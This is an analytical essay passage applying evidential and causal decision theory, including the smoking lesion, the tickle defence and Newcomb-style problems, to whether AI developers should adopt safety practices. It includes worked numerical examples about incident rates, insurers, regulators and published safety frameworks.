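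Adoption takes the place of smoking on the causal diagram, but in the decision it corresponds to abstaining, because each means giving something up and is evidence of a good outcome. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a numerical version of the smoking case in which cancer has a utility of −10, smoking has a utility of 1, and the chance of cancer is 80% among smokers and 20% among others. Under EDT, smoking comes to −7 and abstaining to −2, so a smoker should give up a harmless pleasure. EDT likewise implies that the developer should accept a loss of 5 to adopt a practice that does no good.

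The case for EDT is that adopters do have fewer incidents, and any developer would rather be in the group with the lower rate. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* answers the same argument about Newcomb's problem by pointing out that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but nobody gets rich by buying the ticket. It adds that a friend who could see into the opaque box would always advise taking both boxes. Similarly, a friend who knew the developer's type would always advise against adopting, because adopting raises the average loss from 10 to 15 for a careful developer and from 40 to 45 for a careless one.

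EDT can also favour ignorance. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of EDT would pay not to learn what is in the opaque box before choosing. The developer would similarly avoid an auditor who offered to tell it its type. With the audit, it expects a loss of 28, because it would then decline the practice whatever the result. Without the audit, it would adopt the practice and expect a loss of 22.5. It would therefore accept an extra loss of up to 5.5 to avoid the audit, unless it also took its own refusal as bad news. This is a serious objection to following EDT here. Defenders of EDT usually answer such cases with the tickle defence, the argument that an agent who notices its own desire learns nothing further about the hidden cause from its act.

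### When the theories agree

CDT and EDT both recommend the practice once it reduces risk enough. If it cuts every developer's risk by a fraction r, a follower of CDT expects adoption to reduce its loss by 28r on average but add 5, so it adopts when r is more than 5/28, or about 18%. With a cut of a quarter, the follower of CDT expects a loss of 26 if it adopts and 28 if it doesn't, the follower of EDT expects 18.1 and 37.7, and both adopt. But the follower of CDT would accept an added loss of at most 7 from adopting, while the follower of EDT would accept up to 24.6.

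A developer that follows EDT could also adopt a harmful practice. If the practice raised everyone's risk by a quarter, the developer would still adopt it, because it would expect a loss of 26.9 if it adopted and 37.7 if it didn't. The developer would decline only if the practice raised everyone's risk by more than about 87%.

The two theories agree more easily when the stakes are higher. If an incident costs 1,000 instead of 100 and the practice still costs 5, the threshold for CDT falls from 18% to 1.8%. For the disasters that safety frameworks are supposed to prevent, a low-cost practice needs only a small effect to be worth adopting on either theory.

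But real developers do not know r. Schmidtz and Wright point out that smoking looks sensible in the lesion case only because it is stipulated to be harmless. Someone who is unsure whether smoking causes cancer has an ordinary causal reason to abstain. Suppose a developer thinks the practice either cuts risk by a quarter or does nothing. If the developer follows CDT, it adopts the practice when it is more than about 71% confident that the practice works if an incident costs 100, or more than 7% confident if an incident costs 1,000. The correlation is useful to this developer as evidence that the practice works, provided the developer first allows for the part that selection would produce anyway.

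Fisher himself accepted this kind of reasoning. He called it perfectly rational for a man who doesn't much care about smoking to give it up as insurance against a danger he cannot assess. He objected to public campaigns that frightened millions of smokers before the evidence was conclusive.

A developer could also be unsure which decision theory is right, and CDT has difficulties of its own. Egan accepts the case against EDT but also gives a counterexample to CDT, in which Mary is considering shooting Alfred. A hit would be worth 10 to her, a miss −10, and not shooting 0. She has practised and believes she would probably hit him if she tried. But she knows that a brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim, and that most people who shoot have it and miss. Under CDT, she relies on the belief about her aim that she held before choosing, so she shoots. Egan thinks this is irrational,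 since she confidently expects shooting to turn out worse than not shooting. A developer would be in Mary's position if a practice backfired when careless companies tried it, and most of the companies that tried it were careless.

MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, argues that a choice should take account of uncertainty about which decision theory is correct. A simple method is to weight each theory's result by the probability that the theory is correct. For the useless practice, adopting is better by 15.2 under EDT and worse by 5 under CDT, so a developer using this method would adopt it if they gave EDT more than about a 25% chance of being correct. This calculation assumes that the two theories' stakes can be measured on a single scale, which is debatable. MacAskill himself thinks that accounting for this uncertainty provides strong new arguments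 for CDT.

### The lesion as ordinary confounding

Sjölander, a statistician at the Karolinska Institute, complains that philosophers often call one decision theory better than another without saying how they measure performance. His 2026 paper supplies a measure. He first represents the smoking-lesion problem as a causal model, in which each variable depends on its direct causes and on an error term that stands for all other influences on it. An agent is one set of values for the error terms, and a population is a distribution of such agents.

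He then adds two variables, the decision theory an agent follows and the agent's model of the world, which together determine what a follower of EDT or CDT does. If everyone followed one of these theories, and the lesion influenced neither the theory nor the model, the lesion would not affect who smokes. The correlation must therefore come from people who choose in some other way. Among the 100 developers, it likewise comes from companies that did not use EDT or CDT to decide.

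Sjölander measures a theory by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker got the whole population to follow it, for example through education. He assumes that agents have correct figures for the quantities their theory uses, and that the theory affects their welfare only through the act it leads to. Everyone who follows EDT then makes the same choice, as does everyone who follows CDT, because both theories use population averages. He proves that under these assumptions CDT does at least as well as EDT. If all 100 developers applied EDT to the existing incident rates, they would all adopt the useless practice and lose 33 each on average. If they all applied CDT, none would adopt it and they would lose 28 each. The industry would therefore lose 500 more a year under EDT, with no reduction in incidents.

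He also proposes a third theory, "personal decision theory", under which agents consider what an act would do for them instead of for the average member of the population. Suppose again that the practice cuts risk by a quarter. If all developers follow CDT, they all adopt and lose 26 on average. If each knew its own type, the careful ones would decline, because the practice would save them only 2.5 and cost 5, while the careless ones would adopt. The average loss would be 25. Sjölander proves that his theory is optimal under his assumptions, but the proof requires each agent to know exactly how each act would turn out for it, which no real developer knows.

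A defender of EDT could object that evaluating decision theories by the results of an intervention favours CDT from the start. But those results are what matter to a policy-maker, and CDT doesn't always do better by this measure. In Newcomb's problem with the usual sums of money, EDT does better if converting players from CDT to EDT reduces by more than 0.1 percentage points the chance that the predictor expects them to take both boxes. The smoking lesion case has no such exception, because teaching people decision theory cannot remove the lesion.

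### Customers, insurers and regulators

EDT and CDT differ only on the developer's own choice, because only the developer's act is a symptom of its carefulness. Suppose a hospital is choosing an AI supplier and will lose 100 if the supplier has an incident. An adopter is careful with probability 75%, so the hospital's expected loss is 17.5 if it buys from an adopter and 37.7 if it buys from a non-adopter. Both figures are correct under either theory. The hospital could reasonably pay up to about 20 more for an adopter's product even if it were certain that the practice is useless.

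An insurer setting premiums can use the same two rates, since it only has to predict incidents, not explain them. But if it can directly observe how careful each developer is, it should stop giving adopters a discount for a practice that has no effect on incidents.

If a customer requires a randomly chosen non-adopter to adopt the practice as a condition of the contract, that company's risk remains 37.7%, because the company itself hasn't changed. The hospital would be wrong to expect the adopters' rate from a supplier that adopted only to win its business.

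A regulator considering a mandate needs the incident rates with everyone adopting and with nobody adopting. For the useless practice, both are 28%. EDT and CDT also agree here, unless passing the law is itself a sign of what the industry is like. But a regulator deciding where to send its inspectors should use the raw rates. If it can visit 52 companies a year, visiting the non-adopters would cover 19.6 of the 28 expected incidents, while visiting 52 companies at random would cover 14.6.

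| Who decides | What about | Useless practice | Practice that cuts risk by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer or insurer | Which developer to choose, what premium to charge | 17.5% against 37.7% | 13.1% against 37.7% |
| Regulator | Which developers to inspect | 17.5% against 37.7% | 13.1% against 37.7% |
| Regulator | Whether to require the practice | 28% against 28% | 21% against 25.9% |
| Developer following EDT | Whether to adopt | 17.5% against 37.7% | 13.1% against 37.7% |
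| Developer following CDT | Whether to adopt | 28% against 28% | 21% against 28% |

The regulator compares the rate under a mandate with the current rate of 25.9% for the practice that works. The current rate is below 28% because 48 developers already use that practice voluntarily.

### How imitation wears out the signal

Customers and insurers that reward adoption change who adopts. Suppose an insurer covers the full cost of incidents and charges each developer the average cost for its group, 17.5 for adopters and 37.7 for the rest. A careless developer can then spend 5 on the practice and cut its premium by 20.2. Because adopting causes the lower premium, the developer will adopt even if it follows CDT and knows that the practice prevents no incidents.

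Suppose half of the 48 careless non-adopters do this. There are then 72 adopters, 36 careful and 36 careless, and their incident rate rises from 17.5% to 25%. The 28 remaining non-adopters have a rate of 35.7%, so the gap between the groups shrinks from 20.2 percentage points to 10.7. The expected number of incidents across the industry is still 28 a year. An insurer that kept charging adopters the old premium would collect 1,260 from them and pay out 1,800. Under a universal mandate, the adopters' rate would be 28%, and an insurer could learn nothing about a developer from the fact that it had adopted.

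Adoption can become uninformative even without a mandate. Once 42 of the 48 careless holdouts adopt, 40% of the companies in each group are careful, and both groups have a rate of 28%. If the other six also adopted and the four careful holdouts did not, the rate would be 28.75% among adopters and 10% among non-adopters, so adoption would be a bad sign.

But the careful holdouts have the same financial reason to adopt. If they do, only careless companies are left without the practice, and an insurer that knows this charges them 40 each. Even the last of them would save money by adopting, since it would pay 5 for the practice and about 28 for insurance. All 100 developers would then use the practice, at a total cost of 500 a year, and it would neither prevent incidents nor distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

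Imitation also affects a developer that follows EDT. Such a developer adopts the practice because of the difference between the two groups, and once about 37 careless holdouts have adopted, that difference is too small to justify the practice's cost. Sjölander notes "a touch of circularity" in EDT, because people choose according to a correlation that their choices help to produce. He replies that an agent's model exists before the choice and can turn out to be correct afterwards. But the model can also turn out to be wrong. If many developers see last year's rates and adopt in the hope of joining the 17.5% group, this year's adopters will have a higher rate.

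A signal lasts longer if it costs careless developers more to send. If the practice cost them 25 instead of 5, the initial discount of 20.2 would be too small to make them copy it. Publishing a document probably costs a careless company about as much as a careful one. Letting outsiders test a model and fixing what they find should cost a careless company more, because it has more to fix. Customers could therefore treat that practice as a good sign for longer.

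## Whether knowing one's own motives removes the correlation

A developer that follows EDT pays for the useless practice because adopting it would be evidence that the developer is careful. Supporters of the tickle defence think this misapplies EDT. They argue that a developer that knows why it wants to adopt the practice already has this evidence, so it learns nothing more about itself by adopting it.

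The philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey developed versions of the argument in the early 1980s. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, traces the name to a variant of Newcomb's problem in which players feel a tickle in the left little finger exactly when the million is in the opaque box. A player who feels it knows the money is there whichever boxes she takes, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it. Real people feel no such tickle, but Eells thought that knowing their own beliefs and desires would likewise keep their choices from giving them further evidence.

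In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion presumably makes people smoke by making them want to. Someone who notices a strong desire to smoke can infer that she probably has the lesion. That is bad news, but she has it before she lights a cigarette, and lighting one doesn't make it worse. To put this more exactly, let T stand for everything the agent knows about its own beliefs and desires, C for the hidden cause and A for the act. If C can influence A only through those beliefs and desires, then

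P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not C)

In other words, among people who want and believe the same things, those with the lesion are no more likely to smoke than those without it. Independence works in both directions, so

P(C | T, A) = P(C | T, not A)

Someone who knows T therefore has the same chance of having the lesion whether she smokes or not. Since smoking does no harm in this story, her chance of cancer is also the same, so under EDT she should smoke if she enjoys it.

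Arif Ahmed, a prominent defender of EDT, endorses the argument in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on the book, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that the argument assumes both that the agent believes the lesion works by causing a desire and that the agent knows its own desires. Jeffrey's version does not require a common cause. He held that agents should judge an act by the probabilities and preferences they expect to have after deliberating. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober (1986) likewise dropped an assumption about how common causes relate to their effects and relied instead on assumptions about rational deliberation.

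### What the developer already knows

The defence is easiest to apply to a developer that knows its own type. Whether its risk is 10% or 40%, adopting the useless practice would not change that risk and would only add the cost of 5, so a developer following either EDT or CDT declines.

The developer doesn't even have to know its type. Suppose the practice appeals to 90% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones, and that each developer adopts it if and only if it finds it appealing. These assumptions produce the same 48 adopters and 52 non-adopters as before. A developer that has noticed its own reaction to the practice can now do the following sums, with an incident still costing 100:

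| Its reaction | Chance that it is careful | Expected loss if it adopts | Expected loss if it declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The practice appeals | 75% | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| It does not appeal | 8% | 42.7 | 37.7 |

The reaction now accounts for the whole difference between the two groups, and adopting the practice adds only its cost. Such a developer also has no reason to avoid an auditor who offers to reveal the developer's type, because it will decline the practice whatever the auditor finds.

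Incident records could not confirm these figures, though. In this example, no developer has found the practice appealing and declined it, so the loss of 17.5 in that case depends on the assumption that carefulness affects adoption only through the practice's appeal.

The defence can work with only partial self-knowledge. Khan derives a formula for when a follower of EDT is indifferent between the two acts in problems structured like Newcomb's. For the useless practice, this happens when adopting raises the developer's probability of being careful by 5/30, or about 17 percentage points. (Adopting the practice loses the developer 5, and a careless developer expects to lose 30 more than a careful one.) The gap in the raw data is 67 points, so self-knowledge has to reduce it to less than 17. If an incident means a loss of 1,000, the threshold falls to under 2 points, so the defence needs much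 better self-knowledge when the stakes are high.

### Agents that do not know what they want

Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, suggested a version in which the lesion influences whether people carry out an intention to smoke. Knowing one's desires would not remove the correlation in that version, because two people with the same desire and intention could still behave differently. Ahmed replies that the real choice is then whether to try to smoke. Trying is not evidence of the lesion, so EDT recommends trying. Schwarz accepts this reply.

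This argument applies well to developers. A board can vote for a safety practice, but its staff have to make it work, and careful companies are probably better at that. If so, the vote is only weak evidence that the company is careful, and a working system a year later is much stronger evidence. When a board that follows EDT decides whether to adopt the practice, it should count only the evidence that comes from attempting it, not the evidence that would come from succeeding.

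Schwarz is more worried about the assumption that rational agents know their desires. Decision theory requires an agent to choose the act that is best by its actual beliefs and desires, which it could do reliably without being able to report them. Ahmed suggests that an agent ignorant of its desire would discover it while deliberating, since deciding to smoke makes it confident that it will smoke. Schwarz answers that the discovery comes too late. Until the agent has made up its mind, smoking would still be bad news, and once it is certain to smoke, EDT has no choice left to evaluate.

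He gives an example in which a gene causes both cancer and an irresistible desire to smoke, so everyone with the gene smokes. The person choosing doesn't have the gene but doesn't know this, and she would slightly prefer smoking to abstaining. If she abstains, she can be confident that she doesn't have the gene, so under EDT she should give up a harmless pleasure. Under CDT she should smoke.

The AI researcher Abram Demski constructed a similar case with robots in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. Half of the robots love smoking and value it at +10, while the others value it at −1 because of the expense. All of them value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every one of them, whether or not it smokes. Each robot has one component that estimates probabilities and another that combines them with the robot's desires to choose an act. The first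 component has no access to the desires, so it can learn the robot's type only from what the robot does.

Suppose all the robots follow EDT, except that each very occasionally does something at random. The robots that dislike smoking then smoke only by accident. If smoke-lovers also smoked only by accident, smoking would not be evidence of being a smoke-lover, and they would start to smoke for pleasure. But if they smoked much more often than the others, smoking would be a near-certain sign of destruction, and they would stop. One commenter calculated that when half the robots are smoke-lovers, the balance is reached when they smoke 1.5 times as often as the others, which is still almost never. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover, and one that doesn't has a 50% chance. The extra 10 percentage points of risk lower the expected value of smoking by 10, which exactly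 cancels the pleasure. The hunter destroys the same robots whether or not they smoke, so the smoke-lovers gain nothing by giving up the pleasure, and they would smoke if they followed CDT.

Demski admits that this is a bad way to design a robot, but he considers it a fair model of one way people are ignorant of their own values. A commenter replied that the same ignorance can also make CDT choose badly. In his version, a smoke-lover gains 10 from smoking if the hunter is going to destroy it but loses 90 if it survives, because smoking makes it ill afterwards. Other robots lose 100 by smoking, and not smoking is worth 0 to every robot. A smoke-lover that follows CDT assigns a 50% probability to being a smoke-lover, calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and abstains. A smoke-lover that follows EDT reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so it smokes and gains 10. The commenter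 blamed the robot's calculation in both versions, because it treats the robot's type as unknown when estimating probabilities but uses a smoke-lover's values for every outcome.

Another commenter defended CDT with a story about a magic sword that rewards good people and curses evil ones. In a country where half the people are evil, someone who cannot tell whether she is good or evil should leave the sword alone. A warm feeling at the thought of holding it would be evidence that she is good, but a robot without introspection would not have that evidence. Demski thought a good theory should use the evidence an act provides without treating the act as a way to control one's type. He proposed comparing each act with its alternative under the probabilities that the act implies. By that rule, a developer would decline the useless practice, since adopting it leaves the developer 5 worse off than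 a company of the same type that declines. But the rule covers only choices between two acts, and Demski concedes that part of his argument for it is circular.

### When the lesion changes how people reason

Even perfect knowledge of one's desires would not remove the correlation if the lesion affected the rule people use to turn desires into decisions. Eells and Ahmed both rejected this possibility. Eells argued that rational people all use the correct rule, so a lesion could not make their rules differ. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also increase smoking among people who had never heard that smoking is linked to cancer. EDT and CDT give these people the same advice, so the lesion must affect them in some way other than changing their decision rule.

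Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, rejects both arguments. Philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for 57 years, so we can hardly assume that careful thinkers all use the same decision rule. Against Ahmed, he imagines a population in which everyone wants to smoke and knows that smokers get cancer more often, but that smoking doesn't cause it. Only their decision rules can then explain who smokes. Smokers feel no informative tickle, because non-smokers have the same desire, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining.

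Neal would smoke anyway. He asks what someone should do if she noticed that people whose decisions she considers rational get cancer more often than people who make foolish ones. It would be strange for her to start making foolish decisions to stay healthy. He also doubts that the tickle defence explains why nearly everyone thinks one should smoke in the original problem. He suspects that people reason causally, and that the defence came later as a way to reach the same conclusion without mentioning causes.

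This kind of lesion is quite plausible for AI developers, because carefulness may largely be a rule for making decisions. A careful company might take any cheap precaution whose benefit is possible but unproven, while a careless one waits for proof. Such a rule would also increase adoption among companies that had never seen the incident statistics, so Ahmed's objection doesn't apply. A board could know exactly what it believed about a practice and how much it feared an incident, and still learn from its own vote which rule it follows.

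### Deliberating until the correlation disappears

Eells and Jeffrey said little about how an agent comes to know its beliefs and desires. Brian Skyrms modelled this as a gradual process in which the agent leans towards whichever act currently looks better. As it leans, it learns about itself, and the correlation between the act and the hidden fact weakens. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains why this model did not bring EDT and CDT together. The correlation is strong while the agent is undecided and disappears only as it becomes certain what it will do. A developer leaning towards the useless practice would lean further towards it until the gap in its probability of being careful had shrunk to 17 points. The two acts would then look equally good, and the deliberation would stall. Skyrms described the equivalent player in Newcomb's problem as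 almost sure to take one box but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

Huttegger's solution is to let the agent keep examining its attitudes when the two acts look equally good. The gap then keeps shrinking until declining looks better, and the agent starts leaning toward declining instead. He shows that in Newcomb's problem nearly every starting point leads to taking both boxes, the act that CDT recommends.

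Khan found that this result does not extend easily to choices where leaning towards one act makes the other look better. In the standard example, Death has an appointment with a woman tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo and is good at predicting where she will be. In the most natural version of Huttegger's model, her choice depends on the beliefs she started with. Egan's shooter, who becomes less likely to hit her target once she decides to fire, has the same kind of problem.

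Huttegger's result also requires the agent to act with what he calls integrity, meaning that its choice depends only on its beliefs, its desires and a decision rule it considers correct. An agent that suspects hidden influences on its choices may never remove the correlation. He regards this as a failure of agency that is a problem for CDT too, since an agent that follows CDT in that position may choose correctly for the wrong reasons.

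Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a case in which no amount of self-knowledge would remove the correlation. Kidnappers toss a fair coin to decide whether to torture John or release him. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red with 90% probability if he will be tortured and 10% if he will not; otherwise it flashes green. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round. The kidnappers then erase his memory, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time. Paying cannot change the result of the coin toss, but if John is someone who pays, the red light in front of him may be one he has already rigged, so it is weaker evidence of torture. In the most carefully specified version, his chance of torture is 90% if he doesn't pay and about 87% if he does, so EDT tells him to pay. This result depends on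 what he actually chooses, not on his desires.

A company with high staff turnover could end up in a similar position. Suppose an alarm for dangerous model behaviour goes off, and the new safety manager can pay to make it more sensitive, which would only add false alarms. If she thinks her predecessor reasoned as she does, her own payment is evidence that he paid too, and therefore that today's alarm is false. A manager who followed EDT might therefore pay to make the company's warnings less informative.

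### How well a company knows itself

David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent that knows itself. He objected that decision theory should also guide partly rational agents, including those that cannot quite tell how strong their desires are. Huttegger replies that philosophers should compare the two theories at their best. That is reasonable for philosophers, but a developer deciding about a safety practice needs advice that suits its actual level of rationality and self-knowledge.

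Companies often lack the self-knowledge that the defence requires. In Demski's robots, one component estimates risks and another contains the robot's preferences. That is a bad design for a robot, but it is not unusual for an organisation to be divided this way. The analysts who forecast incidents may have little idea what the directors will give up to prevent them. If a board adopts a practice by five votes to four, each director may have known her own motives, but none of them knew the result until the count. If careful companies are more likely to have that fifth vote, the result gives even the directors evidence about how careful their company is.

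Public relations can obscure motives further. A company may adopt a practice to reassure customers but announce that it did so out of concern for safety, and after enough repetition its own staff may believe the announcement. Self-flattery has a similar effect. If all 100 developers believe they are careful, a developer with that belief still has only a 40% chance of being careful, and its decision to adopt the practice remains just as informative.

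Even good self-knowledge may not weaken the correlation enough to change what EDT recommends. Suppose a developer has examined itself honestly and is 95% sure that it is careful, but cannot tell in advance whether it is inclined to adopt. If careful and careless companies still adopt with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, adopting would raise its confidence to 98.8% and put its estimated risk of an incident at 10.3%, while declining would lower its confidence to 70.4% and put the risk at 18.9%. A developer following EDT would therefore pay 5 for the useless practice. It would decline only if it began about 97.5% sure that it was careful, or about 96% sure that it was careless. If an incident cost 1,000, a developer that thinks itself careful would have to begin 99.8% sure of it to decline.

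Unlike smokers, who can't inspect their own genes, a developer can look up how often it has delayed a launch over a safety concern, what it spends on testing, and what happened to employees who raised the alarm. A file of these facts, preferably checked by an outsider, is probably an organisation's best substitute for a tickle. If the file captures everything about the company that influences both adoption and incidents, then adopting the practice gives no further evidence about those influences.

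### Whose record applies to this developer?

The incident rates describe companies that adopted the practice for their own reasons. A developer that adopts it because of those rates has a different reason, so it may not belong in the same group. Demski calls the original smoking lesion problem ill-posed because the lesion would not affect who smokes if everyone followed EDT. Sjölander's model also shows this.

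Neal holds that in a genuine Newcomb problem, nothing a player knows about herself should give her reason to think the predictor is more or less accurate in her own case. In his example, a philosophy student faces a predictor that is right about 99% of philosophy students. If she used to be a military intelligence officer, she may doubt that the figure applies to her. Neal observes that it is easier to consider oneself an exception when the predictor is right 90% of the time than when it is right 99.99% of the time. Exceptions are common in the industry of 100 developers, where a quarter of the adopters are careless.

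A developer now considering the practice also knows that it is one of the 52 companies that had not adopted it. Only four of these are careful. If careful and careless holdouts are equally likely to adopt the practice because of the statistics, the new adopters will have the same 37.7% risk as the remaining holdouts, and adopting will not be evidence that a developer is careful.

But careful companies may take statistics more seriously. Suppose two of the four careful holdouts and 12 of the 48 careless ones adopt the practice because of the figures. The new adopters would then have a 35.7% risk and the remaining holdouts 38.4%. The difference is 2.7 points, down from the original 20.2. A follower of EDT would no longer pay 5 for the useless practice if an incident costs 100, but still would if an incident costs 1,000. The reference-class argument therefore removes most of the correlation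 in this example, but what remains can still matter when a developer is trying to prevent a disaster.

### Rivals that reason alike

Ahmed does accept one kind of realistic Newcomb problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma. In his version, two players each decide whether to take $1,000, and each receives $1 million only if the other leaves the $1,000 behind. Whatever the other player does, taking the $1,000 leaves a player $1,000 richer, so CDT recommends it. But if the players are alike, leaving it is evidence that the other player will leave it too. Lewis calculated that EDT recommends leaving it if each player's choice predicts the other's with an average reliability above 50.05%.

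If the two players merely shared an inclination to take the money, each could notice this "tickle" before choosing, which would remove this correlation. Ahmed argues that they may instead share a way of deliberating. A player can then know all her beliefs and desires and still not know what she will decide. She finds out by deciding, and so also learns something about the other player. Neal finds it odd that Ahmed allows a shared way of deliberating here after dismissing a lesion that affects the decision rule.

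Two rival AI developers could face the same problem. A safety practice might leave the company that adopts it worse off by 5 but its rival better off by 20, for example by preventing an accident that would discredit the whole industry. Both do better if both adopt than if neither does, but each does better by declining, whatever the other does. A developer that follows EDT adopts if doing so raises its probability that the rival adopts by more than 5/20, or 25 percentage points. If it has four such rivals, and each one's adoption would benefit it by 20, a rise of more than 6.25 points for each is enough.

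The size of the rise depends on what the developer already knows about companies like itself. In Neal's model of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player treats her own choice as one more observation of how people in her group behave, so it changes her expectations less the more choices she has already seen. Applied to the developers, the model implies that a follower of EDT with one rival would stop adopting after seeing about three comparable decisions, evenly split. With four rivals, it would stop after seeing about 15. A developer that believed its rivals reasoned almost exactly as it did would keep adopting for longer.

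Neal thinks a selfish player should take the money. If people from one group are paired at random, those who leave the money face the same mix of partners as those who take it, and end up $1,000 poorer on average. Players who leave it could do better overall if there were several groups and some were much more cooperative than others, but leaving the money doesn't put a player in a more cooperative group. He thinks people who feel she should leave it are objecting morally to selfishness. A developer that cares about harm to its rivals or the public has a more direct reason to adopt a safety practice, and CDT takes that reason into account too. The same is true if rivals can see what the developer does and are likely to copy it.

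A developer's choice is also better evidence about some rivals than about others. Neal gives the example of a conscientious liberal who regards her own decision to vote as a sign that conscientious people in general will vote. Most of them are conservatives, so under EDT she should stay at home. A careful developer could reason the same way about delaying a risky release. If its delay is evidence that other careful companies will delay, but is not evidence about careless ones, then it is evidence that the careless companies will have the market to themselves, which would count against the delay under EDT.

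## When the practice changes the developer, or works only for some

A safety practice can make the developer that adopts it more careful, whereas in the smoking lesion problem smoking cannot cause the lesion. For example, a company that begins testing its models before release has to hire testers, and a few years later one of them may persuade the chief executive to delay a launch. A practice may also prevent incidents at some developers and have no effect at others, while smoking in the lesion problem is harmless to everyone.

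### A practice that makes developers careful

Suppose the practice has no direct effect on incidents but turns a fifth of the careless developers that adopt it into careful ones. The average risk among initially careless adopters then falls from 40% to 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34%, while careful developers stay at 10%. If all 100 developers adopted the practice, the industry's incident rate would fall from 28% to 24.4%.

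Whether an analyst finds this effect depends on when the analyst measures carefulness:

| Carefulness measured | Type | Adopters' risk | Non-adopters' risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | Careful | 10% | 10% |
| Before adoption | Careless | 34% | 40% |
| After adoption | Careful | 10% | 10% |
| After adoption | Careless | 40% | 40% |

The later measurement makes the practice look useless because the companies it changed now count as careful, so the analyst credits their lower risk to carefulness. The earlier measurement keeps those companies in the careless group, where risk is 6 points lower with the practice than without it.

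Carefulness before adoption is a confounder, so the analyst should adjust for it. Carefulness after adoption is a mediator, a variable through which a cause produces its effect, and the analyst should not adjust for it. The diagram needs both:

- carefulness before → adoption
- carefulness before → carefulness after
- adoption → carefulness after
- carefulness after → incidents

Adjusting for carefulness measured after adoption can even make a helpful practice look harmful. Suppose half of the careless companies are stubborn, with a risk of 50%, and half are persuadable, with a risk of 30%. The practice has no effect on the stubborn companies but makes 40% of the persuadable ones careful, which cuts the risk of those companies to 10%. The average risk of all the initially careless adopters falls from 40% to 36%. But the adopters that are still careless are now mostly stubborn, and their average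 risk is 42.5%. Careless non-adopters average 40%, so the practice appears to have raised risk.

An AI developer's culture before it adopted a safety practice may be hard to measure. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, so a survey of its staff today would measure a culture that the framework may have helped form. An analyst would need records from before that date, when the company was much smaller.

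A practice that changes its adopters also gives a developer that follows CDT a reason to adopt it, whereas the smoker has no such reason to abstain. If an incident costs 100 and the practice costs 5, a developer that knows it is careless will adopt, because it expects the practice to reduce its expected incident costs by 6. A developer that considers itself typical expects a reduction of only 3.6, so it declines.

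A practice can also make developers less careful, for example if managers relax once a framework is in place. Suppose the practice still makes a fifth of careless adopters careful, but makes a tenth of careful ones careless. Three-quarters of current adopters are careful, so their incident rate would rise from 17.5% to about 18.3%. But if every developer adopted the practice, the industry's rate would fall from 28% to 25.6%. The practice would therefore be worth considering for the industry even though it would harm its current adopters as a group.

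### Have frameworks changed AI developers?

Anthropic (2026) believes that its Responsible Scaling Policy changed the company. The policy required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic hoped this would force it to treat the safeguards as conditions for launch. It reports that the policy led it to develop better classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers, mainly about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025.

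The account is plausible, but nobody knows what Anthropic would have built without the policy. A company that volunteers to write the first framework in its industry might well have built good classifiers anyway. Anthropic also says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies within months. If so, comparing the three companies would understate the policy's effect, because the policy changed Anthropic's rivals too.

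The same policy also created an incentive to play down danger. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to slow down while its competitors kept going. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. But the practice itself created the pressure, which would be strongest at companies that took their own rules seriously.

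David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, resigned in October 2026. According to Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’*, he thinks AI companies need to change their culture, and that the problem goes deeper than specific rules or new laws. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson's criticism is evidence that a developer can have a framework for years without becoming careful enough to satisfy someone who worked on it. But it is weak evidence about the framework's effect, since OpenAI might have been even less careful without one.

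### Practices that help only some developers

Outside testers can find a flaw in a model, but the developer has to fix it. Testing may therefore help careful companies and do nothing for careless ones. The blogger thezvi argues similarly in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that companies determined to get around rules will always manage it. Other practices could help careless companies most. Cutting off internet access during training might add little protection at a company that already contains its models in several other ways, but a great deal at one that has no other safeguards.

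Suppose a practice halves careful developers' risk, from 10% to 5%, and does nothing for careless ones. Since 36 of the 48 current adopters are careful, the practice lowers the adopters' risk by an average of 3.75 percentage points. But if every developer adopted it, the industry's average risk would be only 2 points lower than if none did, at 26% instead of 28%.

Now suppose the practice cuts careless developers' risk from 40% to 30% and does nothing for careful ones. It lowers the current adopters' average risk by only 2.5 percentage points, because 12 of them are careless. It would lower the non-adopters' average risk by 9.2 points, because 48 of them are careless.

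The effect on adopters can therefore be very different from the effect on non-adopters, which is the average difference the practice would make to the remaining developers if they took it up. The table compares these effects with the raw gap in incident rates between the two groups, all in percentage points:

| What the practice does | Raw gap | Effect on adopters | Effect on non-adopters | Everyone adopts instead of no one |
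|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turns a fifth of careless developers careful | 21.7 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Cuts careless developers' risk from 40% to 30% | 22.7 | 2.5 | 9.2 | 6 |
| Halves careful developers' risk | 23.9 | 3.75 | 0.4 | 2 |

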